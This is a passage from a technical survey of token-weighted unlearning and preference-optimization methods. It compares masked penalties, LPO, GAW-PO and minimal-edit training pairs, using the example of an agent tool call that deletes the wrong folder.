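Forgetting is the relative drop in the judge's score on facts to be forgotten, and the last column shows the damage, which is the relative drop on facts to be kept. With the saturated penalty, the correct mask greatly improved forgetting and more than halved the damage. With the log-probability penalty, the same mask did no better overall than a saturated penalty on every token. This may be because the log-probability penalty keeps changing the model after it has forgotten the answer, so a trainer must keep training short or gentle to protect everything else. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between the two penalties is very large.

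For tool calls, this means that the choice of penalty may matter as much as the choice of tokens. The saturated penalty pushes a token's logit down with a strength of

$$p^{\beta}(1-p)(1+\beta \log p)$$

which reaches zero at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it pushes `data` down with a strength of 0.40 at the start, compared with 0.02 for unlikelihood and 0.98 for the log-probability penalty, and it stops at about one in 22,000. The trainer has to choose $\beta$ with care. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the stopping point is 0.14, so training would make `data` more likely than its present 0.02. The penalty also squeezes `cache` just as the others do.

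General benchmarks showed little of the damage in these experiments. In a larger test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an unmasked log-probability penalty with a retain term lowered the model's score on the other authors by 17.3%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 66.6% to 66.1%. The steady HumanEval scores in the SafeCoder ablation are therefore less reassuring.

### Selecting tokens without labels

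Most unlearning methods rely on a guess about which tokens state the fact. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the probability of each answer token changes. They combine this change with the model's uncertainty at that position and penalise the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. On TOFU, they scored how readily Llama-2-7B could reproduce the original answers. Before unlearning, the score was 0.81 for the answers to be forgotten and 0.84 for those to be kept.

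| Penalty | To forget, all tokens | To forget, selected tokens | To keep, all tokens | To keep, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Log-probability, weaker on unlikely tokens | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Penalising only selected tokens improved both forgetting and retention in every row of the table. A smaller total penalty could explain the better retention, but not the better forgetting. The gain was smallest for the penalty that already weakens on unlikely tokens. Even the best method in the table lost about a fifth of the score on answers it should have kept.

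Wu and Zhou found the same pattern when they removed hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, penalising only selected tokens lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised MMLU from 54.8% to 56.9%, close to the original 57.9%. On TOFU, penalising only 10% of the tokens left some knowledge in place, while penalising 60% brought back much of the damage. In a tool call, the share of decisive tokens may be much smaller than 20%, so a fixed percentage would be a poor rule.

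Some selection methods helped less. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two helper models on different parts of the data and selected the tokens whose probabilities differed clearly between the two. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the original model scored 0.55 for retained knowledge. The better version of their method lowered this to 0.20, and the same log-probability penalty on all tokens, also with a retain term, lowered it to 0.17. On TOFU, selection raised the score on the other authors from 0.39 to 0.44 but lowered the score on real-world facts from 0.73 to 0.62. Unmasked NPO with a retain term scored higher on the other authors, at 0.48, with nearly the same forgetting.

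One reason may be that Wan and colleagues penalised a window of five tokens around each selected one, to remove the whole phrase. Around `data`, that window would include parts of the path and the closing punctuation, which safe deletions need. The choice of penalty may also have limited the method. Yüce and colleagues tested both versions of it, and neither did as well overall as a saturated penalty on every token.

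*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. This requires no helper model. Entropy tends to be higher for names and facts, which have several plausible alternatives, than for words like "the", which often have none. On labelled TOFU answers, entropy separated facts from other tokens better than the earlier scores the paper tested.

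Entropy would also be a roughly correct guide to where the penalty belongs in the deletion call. It is 0.38 at the last path segment, but only 0.10 at the tool name if `delete_path` has a probability of 0.98 and one alternative has the rest. But if the agent were equally likely to call the tool or ask a question, the entropy at that choice would be 0.69, and the heaviest penalty would fall on the decision to use the tool.

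Yüce and colleagues instead let the retain term determine the weights. During unlearning, a small function scores each token from the model's hidden state and learns to select tokens that the model can stop writing without doing worse on the retained examples. With a modified saturated penalty, these learned weights gave 84.4% forgetting and a 6.3% loss on the other authors, close to the result with true labels. Yüce and colleagues also proved that the approach finds the right tokens if those tokens separate cleanly from the rest and the trainer knows what share of tokens to select.

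On tool calls, such a function would probably learn not to penalise `delete_path`, because the retained examples would contain many safe deletions. It could also learn not to penalise `data` if some of those examples correctly delete a folder of that name. This problem doesn't arise in TOFU, because the model should forget an author's genre whenever someone asks for it.

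## Preference objectives that weight tokens

A masked penalty lowers the probability of `data` but doesn't control which token gains in its place. A preference objective trains on the safe call at the same time, so the trainer can also choose the replacement. For a token at position $t$, let $r_t = \log(p_t/p_t^{\text{ref}})$ compare its probability with the one under the reference model. DPO adds up these log-ratios over each call, and a trainer can multiply every term by a weight:

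$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t w_t^{+} r_t^{+} - \beta\sum_t w_t^{-} r_t^{-}\right)$$

Here $w_t^{+}$ is the weight of token $t$ in the chosen call and $w_t^{-}$ is the weight of token $t$ in the rejected one. If every weight is 1, the objective is ordinary DPO. If each weight is either 0 or 1, the weights act as a mask.

In ordinary DPO, the tokens before the first difference between the chosen and rejected calls cancel. With weights, each of these tokens keeps a net weight of $w_t^{+} - w_t^{-}$. If a method weakens the penalty on `delete_path` in the rejected call but leaves its weight in the chosen call at 1, training makes the tool name more likely. The weights on the closing quote and brackets also matter, because these tokens come after the difference and don't cancel.

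The experiments described here used programs, mathematics, general questions and chat. None of them scored tool calls, so the figures for `delete_path` are calculations.

### Token-level losses with equal weights

Token-level DPO (TDPO), which Zeng, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't single out any tokens, despite its name. As Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAW-PO*, it rewrites the preference objective token by token but gives every token the same weight. It also adds a term based on the forward KL divergence from the reference model at each position:

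$$\sum_j p_j^{\text{ref}} \log\frac{p_j^{\text{ref}}}{p_j}$$

This divergence grows when a token that is likely under the reference model loses probability. If training lowers `data` from 0.02 to 0.003 and `cache` from 0.08 to 0.038, as one masked log-probability step did for `cache`, the divergence is 0.040. If `cache` instead keeps its probability and `tmp` gains all that `data` loses, the divergence is only 0.021. The extra term could therefore protect `cache`, but it doesn't direct the penalty at the dangerous token.

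*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared TDPO with DPO on chat. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TDPO scored higher on the MT-Bench benchmark (7.85 against 7.66) and slightly lower on AlpacaEval (50.0% against 50.4%).

### Localized preference optimization

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, added a mask to a preference loss. They had GPT-4o write nearly 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs, each pair with a short explanation of the flaw and the fix. They fine-tuned each model to write the explanation followed by the secure program, then applied localized preference optimization (LPO).

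A diff between the two programs supplies the masks, which mark on average 15.6% of the insecure program and 26.1% of the secure one. LPO applies them to SimPO, the loss that divides by response length and uses no reference model:

$$L_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1-m_t^{+})\log p_t^{+}$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\sum_t m_t^{+}\log p_t^{+} - \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\sum_t m_t^{-}\log p_t^{-}$$

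The masks $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ limit $\Delta$ to the marked tokens, and $\gamma$ is a target for the gap. The last term of the loss is an ordinary likelihood loss on all the other tokens of the secure answer, including the explanation. Hasan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, $\gamma$ to 5.4 and the likelihood term's weight $\alpha$ to 0.05.

For the calls that delete `tmp` and `data`, the preference part pushes `tmp` up and `data` down by equal amounts and leaves `cache` alone, as DPO does. If both calls have 20 tokens, the first push has a strength of 0.49, about ten times that of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. The push falls to half its maximum strength only when `data` is about 49,000 times less likely than `tmp`. These settings suit programs of around 20 lines, where dividing by length gives each token less weight, so a trainer would probably need a smaller $\beta$ for short calls.

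The mask also gives zero weight in $\Delta$ to the shared tokens before an extra `--dry-run`, so SimPO's division by length no longer makes those tokens less likely.

Omissions cause less trouble for LPO than for a masked penalty. When the dangerous command lacks `--dry-run`, the diff marks nothing in it, so the second sum in $\Delta$ is empty. But the diff does mark `--dry-run` in the safe command, so LPO makes the flag more likely and the closing quote that would end the command too early less likely. With only the chosen side left, $\Delta$ can never rise above zero, so the loss keeps raising the flag's probability at nearly full strength, like supervised fine-tuning on the missing flag.

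### What the likelihood term prevents

Hasan and colleagues found that without the likelihood term, models tended to write incoherent or unparseable code. The masked loss covers only the marked tokens, so an update that improves them and spoils the rest of the program still lowers the loss. Security analysers could pass such code as secure, because they look for known flaws and don't check whether a program does its job. An agent could fail in a similar way by writing a path that doesn't exist. The call would destroy nothing, so a test that counted only harmful deletions would score it as safe.

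The ablation on StarCoder2-7B shows the size of the effect. The security column is the share of valid programs in which the analysers found at least one flaw, so lower is better. The last column is the share of HumanEval-X programming problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Insecure programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning on secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
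| Fine-tuning, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then LPO without the likelihood term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

SimPO barely changed the fine-tuned model, which suggests that its settings were too gentle. It used a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, compared with 10 and 5.4 for full LPO, so the mask alone doesn't explain the gap between their results. LPO without the likelihood term is a better comparison because it shared SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$, though the learning rates may have differed. In that comparison, confining the loss to the marked tokens cut insecure programs from 32.0% to 8.0%, but it also cut problems solved from 38.3% to 27.4%. Full LPO avoided the drop in problems solved on this test, probably because of the likelihood term.

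Results for the other models are less tidy:

| Model | Insecure, SimPO | Insecure, LPO | HumanEval-X, SimPO | HumanEval-X, LPO | MBXP, SimPO | MBXP, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.6% | 51.3% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 32.9% | 15.6% | 37.0% | 37.2% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 14.7% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 47.2% | 44.9% |

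All four models wrote fewer insecure programs with LPO, but they also solved fewer problems on MBXP, a second coding benchmark. Mistral also lost nearly eight points on HumanEval-X. So the likelihood term limited the collateral suppression but didn't eliminate it.

The coding tests may also have missed some of the damage. LPO had trained the models on programs that followed an explanation. The security tests prompted the model to write an explanation first, but the coding tests prompted it to go straight to the program. When Hasan and colleagues removed the explanations from training, StarCoder2 solved only 18.8% of the HumanEval-X problems, even with the likelihood term still in place. They attribute the drop to over-optimising for security. Another possible reason is that the training context now matched the coding tests, which exposed damage that had previously been limited to programs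 following an explanation. An agent would have to make its safe deletions in much the same context as the dangerous ones, so similar damage might affect them.

The diff also marked edits unrelated to the flaw. In one pair, the insecure program forces an outdated encryption protocol. The secure program removes that setting but also adds a time limit and error handling. The trained models sometimes added similar error handling where it was unnecessary. Label quality mattered about as much as the mask. When StarCoder2 trained on GPT-4o's first drafts, in which 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs still had flaws, 30.7% of the programs it wrote were insecure.

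LPO transferred to new kinds of mistake. Hasan and colleagues removed from the training data every vulnerability type that appears in two of the security benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, StarCoder2 then wrote insecure programs 16.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% before training. They didn't report results for fine-tuning alone on the reduced dataset, so the mask may account for only part of the improvement.

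### Training towards the mistake and subtracting the result

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, reused LPO and tested security and function on the same programs. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before. They trained one copy of each model with LPO to prefer secure code and another, with the preference reversed, to prefer vulnerable code. This gave two task vectors, $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$, which they combined with the original weights:

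$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

Subtracting a vector that also contains general skill risks removing that skill. After ordinary fine-tuning, the secure and vulnerable vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), apparently because both contained a good deal of knowledge about how to write this sort of program. With LPO, the similarities ranged from −0.73 to 0.03. They were lower partly by design, because the preference parts of the two LPO losses are mirror images.

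If a trainer fine-tuned a copy of an agent on whole calls that delete `data`, then subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original agent, the agent might also lose some of its ability to write `delete_path`. The vector should contain less of that ability if the loss is applied only to the dangerous argument.

The table gives the share of programs that both worked and passed the security check. Wang and colleagues trained LPO on the 803 pairs that He and Vechev had collected. SafeCoder had a much larger dataset.

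| Model | Original | SafeCoder | LPO alone | LPO with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 75.3% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 69.4% | 63.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 68.0% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

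LPO alone improved five of the six models but beat SafeCoder on only two. On functionality alone, it improved three models and made three worse. Subtracting a multiple of $\tau_{\text{insec}}$ helped every model, though larger multiples could reduce functionality. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 17 tasks, so one task accounts for almost six percentage points.

### Weights from gradients

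LPO treats every token outside the diff as harmless and every token inside it as equally important. GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, instead estimates how much a penalty on each rejected token would interfere with learning the chosen response.

Let $g_t^{-}$ be the gradient of $\log p_t^{-}$ with respect to the model's weights, which is the direction of change that would make the rejected token more likely. Let $g_{\text{pair}}^{+}$ be the corresponding direction for the chosen response in the same pair, and $g_{\text{global}}^{+}$ the average of these directions over the whole dataset. If $g_t^{-}$ points the same way as one of them, penalising the token would undo something that the chosen responses teach. GAW-PO measures this with a dot product and turns the result into a weight:

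$$s_t = \max\!\left(g_t^{-}\cdot g_{\text{pair}}^{+},\; g_t^{-}\cdot g_{\text{global}}^{+}\right), \qquad w_t^{-} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

The maximum in the denominator is taken over the tokens of the same rejected response. All tokens of the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The penalty on the most dangerous token is therefore at most 2.7 times the penalty on the most useful one, a much smaller difference than a mask creates.

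Tokens the model predicts confidently have tiny gradients, so a few surprising tokens would otherwise dominate the chosen direction. GAW-PO therefore divides each chosen token's gradient by $2(1-p_t)$ before summing the gradients.

For the deletion call, the calculation gives `data` a score of −0.52 and `delete_path` 0.02, using only the last layer's gradients and the pair's own direction. These scores are in units of the squared length of the hidden state, which is assumed equal at both positions. The resulting weights are 0.73 for `data` and 0.49 for the tool name. The tool name has a weight of 1 in the chosen call, so its net weight is 0.51 and GAW-PO makes it more likely. That could counteract collateral suppression, but it could also encourage deletions nobody asked for.

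The maximum in the formula for $s_t$ can weaken the penalty on `data`, because a token counts as conflicting only if it conflicts with both directions. If chosen calls elsewhere in the dataset correctly delete a folder called `data`, the token might score 0.01 against the average direction. The maximum would then be 0.01 instead of −0.52, and the weight of `data` would fall to 0.38. These correct deletions would therefore reduce the penalty on dangerous ones, but the dataset would need them to teach the model when deleting `data` is safe.

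Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. To reduce computation, they measured the gradients in a small set of added weights that approximates the full network. Computing the scores still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them.

GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, 0.97 points above DPO's 41.02. It came first on eight of them, but on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 29.8% against DPO's 33.3%. GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high as DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, they behaved similarly at large values of $\beta$, so the weights may explain little of the 0.97 points.

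The stronger evidence comes from small values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO reached its best average in the sweep, 47.8, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's average at any setting.

Two controls at this value separate the effect of choosing the right tokens from that of a smaller total penalty. One gave every rejected token the average weight, 0.489, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1:

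| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| All 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 76.6 |

Halving the penalty everywhere was enough to prevent the collapse. This change leaves the shared tokens before the first difference with a positive net weight, so it works partly like the likelihood term in LPO. The choice of tokens added about two points on average but 13 on HumanEval+. The code result is more relevant to agents than the average because programs, like tool calls, have to follow a strict format, and a wrong program may share much of its structure with a correct one.

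Some of the individual weights also look right for structured text. In a rejected answer to a task that required extracting drug combinations as JSON, correctly copied drug names and brackets received low weights, while tokens that began an invented combination received high ones. A marker that opens a code block got a high weight in an answer where the instructions forbade extra text, and a low weight in one where they didn't. But GAW-PO calculates the weights once, before training, so the tool name's weight wouldn't adapt if the name became less likely during training. NTHR's scores, by contrast, depend on the model's current probabilities.

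### Other sources of weights

Several other methods take their weights from signals that are easier to obtain or less direct. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the deletion call.

| Method | Where the weights come from | Extra cost | Would it pick out `data`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | the gap between two models, trained with normal and reversed preferences | two training runs | probably, but with a limited extra weight |
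| SePO | token scores from a model trained with DPO | one training run | probably, along with several shared tokens |
| SparsePO | a mask learned during training | extra parameters to train | uncertain |
| ConfPO | the model's own confidence | very little | probably, while `data` is unlikely |
| AAO | similarity between tokens in the two responses | very little | yes, if `data` is absent from the safe call |
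| Frequent-token masking | token counts in the training data | very little | only if `data` is uncommon |
| W-DOOR | the ratio between a DPO-trained model and the reference | one training run | no, because the weights apply only to the safe response |

TIS-DPO's two helper models would differ mainly at the last path segment, because the shared prefix cancels when they train on the pair. That makes its score more specific than one from models fine-tuned on separate collections of good and bad calls. But in the version that Dutulescu and colleagues tested, a limit on the log-ratio caps the weight of a clearly bad token at about 1.65 times that of a neutral one. TI-DPO, another method in their comparison, uses the size of a gradient to measure how strongly the output depends on each token. A tool name could score highly without being wrong.

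SePO trains on a fixed share of the tokens, 30% in the comparison by Saini and colleagues. In a 20-token call that is six tokens, although only one may be decisive. The other five would come from the path, the tool name or the punctuation. SparsePO learns a mask over the tokens, with a small penalty for keeping many of them, so it could keep only a single path segment. However, it trains the mask on the same preference data as the model, and the mask may also keep tokens that differ between safe and dangerous calls only by accident.

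A rule that selects low-probability tokens would select `data`, with a probability of 0.02, and skip `delete_path`, with a probability of 0.98. It would also select an unusual but correct file name. The rule would fail worst in a context where the model gives `data` a probability of 0.90, because it would then skip the dangerous token.

Frequent-token masking is the simplest method in the table. Saini and colleagues counted tokens in 4,000 training pairs and gave a weight of zero to every token that made up more than 0.2% of the text, about 50 tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct this raised the AlpacaEval score from 50.4% to 53.1%. The result was sensitive to the number of tokens masked. Masking about 25 gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than DPO. Masking 50 random tokens made little difference, but this is a weak control because most of the more than 128,000 tokens in the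 vocabulary hardly ever appear.

In 20-token calls, a token that appears once every 25 calls is at the 0.2% threshold. The mask would cover the name of any tool the agent uses more often than that, as a trainer would want, but it would also cover a common folder name such as `data`. The tokens masked for chat included the quotation mark, several digits, the full stop and the asterisk. In a tool call, a quotation mark can end a query before its `WHERE` clause, a digit can change the amount of a payment, and an asterisk can select every file in a folder. A frequency count on tool calls would produce a different list, but it would probably still include quotation marks and digits.

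Frequent-token masking usually has the reverse problem with recipients, because names are rare and it keeps them all. Suppose the safe email goes to Anna and Tom, and the dangerous one goes to Anna, Maria and Tom. A diff marks only Maria's address, but frequent-token masking also keeps Anna's and Tom's. Anna's address cancels because it comes before the two calls differ. Tom's comes after Maria's in the dangerous call, so training lowers its probability there, even though he should get the email.

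W-DOOR addresses a different problem. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, wanted chat models to refuse harmful requests even after they had begun to comply. The method gives each token of the safe response the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is a model already trained with DPO, $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the response and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. Words such as "Sorry" and "However" get high weights because the DPO-trained model uses them far more often. W-DOOR combines this with an NPO penalty on the harmful response, and it doesn't apply these weights there.

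On the deletion call, `tmp` already has a probability of 0.90, so with $\tau$ at 1 its weight can't exceed 1.11. A flag like `--dry-run` could get a weight of 8 if the DPO-trained model raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.8. W-DOOR could therefore help when an agent omits such a flag, or teach it to ask before it deletes. Its penalty is unweighted, though, so it would still apply to the tool name in the dangerous call.

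Dutulescu et al. and Saini et al. each found that their own method worked best. In their tests, other groups' weighting methods did little or no better than DPO. On the 11 benchmarks, DPO averaged 41.0, TIS-DPO 41.3, TI-DPO 40.9 and AAO 40.5. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SePO beat DPO by 0.3 points and SparsePO by 1.0. Token weighting could still help more with tool calls, because these tests contain few pairs in which one token separates a good response from a catastrophic one.

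### When the safe call contains the dangerous token

Suppose that the user wants to copy the customers' records from `data` to `backup`. The agent reverses the arguments and overwrites the records with an old copy:

```
safe:      {"from": "/srv/app/data", "to": "/srv/app/backup"}
dangerous: {"from": "/srv/app/backup", "to": "/srv/app/data"}
```

Both calls contain the same tokens. AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, which are the same wherever a token appears. As Dutulescu and colleagues point out, it therefore treats a rejected token as shared if the chosen response contains it anywhere. Both folder names would match perfectly, so AAO would reduce their weights along with those of the braces. Frequent-token masking would keep both names if they were rare, but only because it does not use the safe call.

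Gradients depend on context, so GAW-PO can do better. Suppose the model gives the correct folder a probability of 0.90 at each position in the safe call. The gradient for the wrong `backup` after `"from"` conflicts with the gradient for the correct `data` in the same place, but agrees with the gradient for the correct `backup` after `"to"`. If the hidden states at the two positions are 80% similar, the agreement cancels four fifths of the conflict. `backup` could still get the highest weight in the call, because GAW-PO divides by the largest score, but the other tokens' weights would be closer to it.

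A diff handles this pair well because the argument names help it align the two folders. Shell commands often lack such names. Suppose the safe command is `cp data backup` and the dangerous one is `cp backup data`. Given the dangerous command first, the Python library that LPO uses matches the two copies of `backup` and marks `data` in both commands. The masked penalty then falls on `data` after `cp backup`, when the model has already chosen the wrong source. LPO still corrects part of the mistake, because training on the safe command makes `data` more likely straight after `cp`. A trainer who also marks the first token where the commands differ would penalise the wrong `backup` directly.

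## Training pairs that differ by a minimal edit

A masked or weighted loss can only use the differences within a training pair, so the trainer also has to choose what differs in each pair. In a minimal-edit pair, the two training examples differ only in the part that determines whether the call is safe.

### Changing the argument, the context or a safeguard

Suppose that `delete_path` also accepts an optional `dry_run` argument, which only previews the deletion. A trainer could then write these examples:

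| Kind of pair | What the user wants | Chosen arguments | Rejected arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument pair | to clear the temporary files | `{"path": "/srv/app/tmp"}` | `{"path": "/srv/app/data"}` |
| Context pair, together with the row above | to remove the records from this server, having archived them and retired the service | `{"path": "/srv/app/data"}` | `{"path": "/srv/app/tmp"}` |
| Safeguard pair | to see what clearing the temporary files would remove | `{"path": "/srv/app/tmp", "dry_run": true}` | `{"path": "/srv/app/tmp"}` |

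An argument pair changes only the argument, while a context pair keeps the same call and changes the context so that the correct label flips. For example, deleting `data` is wrong while the service is running but right once the user has retired it. DPO compares two responses to the same context, so the trainer has to add a separate row for the retired service, with the labels swapped. With a masked penalty, the trainer would penalise `data` when the service is running and apply an ordinary likelihood loss to it when the service is retired.

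The two calls in a safeguard pair differ only in whether they include a precaution, such as `dry_run`. Training also needs flipped pairs, where the right call omits the precaution because the user has already seen and approved the preview. A model trained only on pairs where the right call includes the flag could end up previewing every deletion without completing any.

A model trained only on argument pairs can easily and wrongly learn to avoid the word `data` everywhere. Suppose training lowers the logit of `data` by the same amount $s$ in every context. The DPO loss on the argument pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta s})$, which keeps falling as $s$ grows. But if the model originally favours `data` over `tmp` by 11:1 once the service is retired, $s = 5$ changes those odds to 1:13.

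Adding the retired service changes the total loss to

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta s}) + \log(1+e^{\beta s})$$

The total loss is lowest when $s$ is zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering the logit by 5 in every context would raise the total from 1.386 to 1.448. The model can therefore reduce the loss only by responding to the context.

The two contexts have to be about equally common, though. With three examples of the running service for every two of the retired one, the best value of $s$ is about 4, which is enough to make the agent choose the wrong folder in the retired project. Avoiding the word in both contexts would already lower the loss, although the model could lower it further by using the context.

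Context pairs also make learning slower. If the hidden states in the two contexts are 80% similar, a last-layer update that widens the correct gap by 5 in one context narrows it by 4 in the other, so training on both widens each gap by only 1. This gain comes from the part of the hidden state that distinguishes a running service from a retired one, which is the part the trainer wants the model to use. The trainer should vary the wording of both requests, or the model may learn to delete `data` whenever the word "retired" appears. AgentBoundary's families of test tasks vary the context around a shared set of tools for a similar reason.

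### What a small edit isolates

The main argument for minimal edits is that a preference loss rewards any difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If the safe responses in a dataset are usually longer or contain more explanation, the model can lower the loss by writing longer explanations while still choosing the wrong folder. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because training can't separate the relevant differences from the accidental ones. *DCRM* (2025) turns the same idea into a measure of pair quality, hypothesising that training works better when the desired differences make up a large share of all the differences between two responses.

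To test the idea, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. They call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). In a control dataset, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, so they came from the same strong model but did not closely match the rejected ones. In another, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama.

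They trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions on which it had originally scored 41.45%. The table shows the change in percentage points, for DPO and for APO-zero, a loss of their own:

| Source of the chosen answer | Average edit distance, in characters | DPO, best pass | DPO, average | APO-zero, best pass | APO-zero, average |
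|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the rejected answer (CLAIR) | 1,108 | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | 1,258 | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-4-turbo | 1,607 | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

Revisions did better than fresh answers from the same strong model under both losses. But with DPO, pairing two of Llama's own answers worked even better. The best-pass scores are also biased upward, because the same benchmark was used to choose the pass and to score it. And an edit of 1,108 characters is far from minimal for a tool call. These results support using closer pairs in chat, but they don't cover pairs that differ by one token.

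Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, came much closer to a minimal edit. They split worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into steps. For each correct step, they made a wrong one by replacing every digit with a random digit and changing nothing else. They fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps, then trained it with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they also used wrong steps that a weaker model had written in its own words, again randomising the digits in case a step happened to be right.

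| Training | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66% | 31.50% | 76.11% |
| Fine-tuning on correct steps | 55.43% | 30.71% | 75.60% |
| DPO, randomised digits | 58.91% | 35.04% | 76.02% |
| DPO, three randomised versions of each step | 59.29% | 33.07% | 76.79% |
| DPO, wrong steps by Llama-7B | 56.10% | 30.71% | 77.05% |

On both mathematics tests, changing only the digits worked better than having Llama-7B write the wrong steps, which is consistent with the argument for minimal edits. The gain on AQuA was nine of 254 questions, so the GSM8K result is stronger evidence. The main version made no difference on ARC-Challenge, and Lahlou and colleagues suspect that this is because the science questions need different skills. Similarly, training on pairs that differ in a file path may do little to stop an agent from sending emails to the wrong people.

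Random digits make easy negatives because many of the resulting sums are absurd. A random folder name would be a worse negative, because the folder wouldn't exist and the agent would rarely write it. Lahlou and colleagues say a rejected step should ideally be almost correct or contain an error that a model or person would likely make. For the deletion call, that means substituting a real folder from the same directory.

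### How the safe call can lose probability

The main objection to minimal edits is that near-identical responses can make likelihood displacement worse, so that the safe call loses probability along with the dangerous one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show when this happens. Let $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected calls with respect to the model's weights. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

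$$\Delta\log\pi(y^{+}) = C\left(\|g^{+}\|^2 - g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-}\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^{-}) = C\left(g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-} - \|g^{-}\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size and $\beta$. The more alike the two gradients are, the larger their dot product. If it exceeds the squared length of $g^{+}$, the chosen call becomes less likely.

Pal and colleagues reported in *Smaug* (2024) that the probability of chosen responses fell on datasets with small edit distances between the chosen and rejected responses. Yuan and colleagues later worked out which tokens are responsible when the two responses differ by one token in the middle. The tokens before the edit keep their probabilities, the chosen token at the edit becomes more likely, and the shared tokens after it become less likely, so the chosen response's probability falls further when the shared ending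 is longer.

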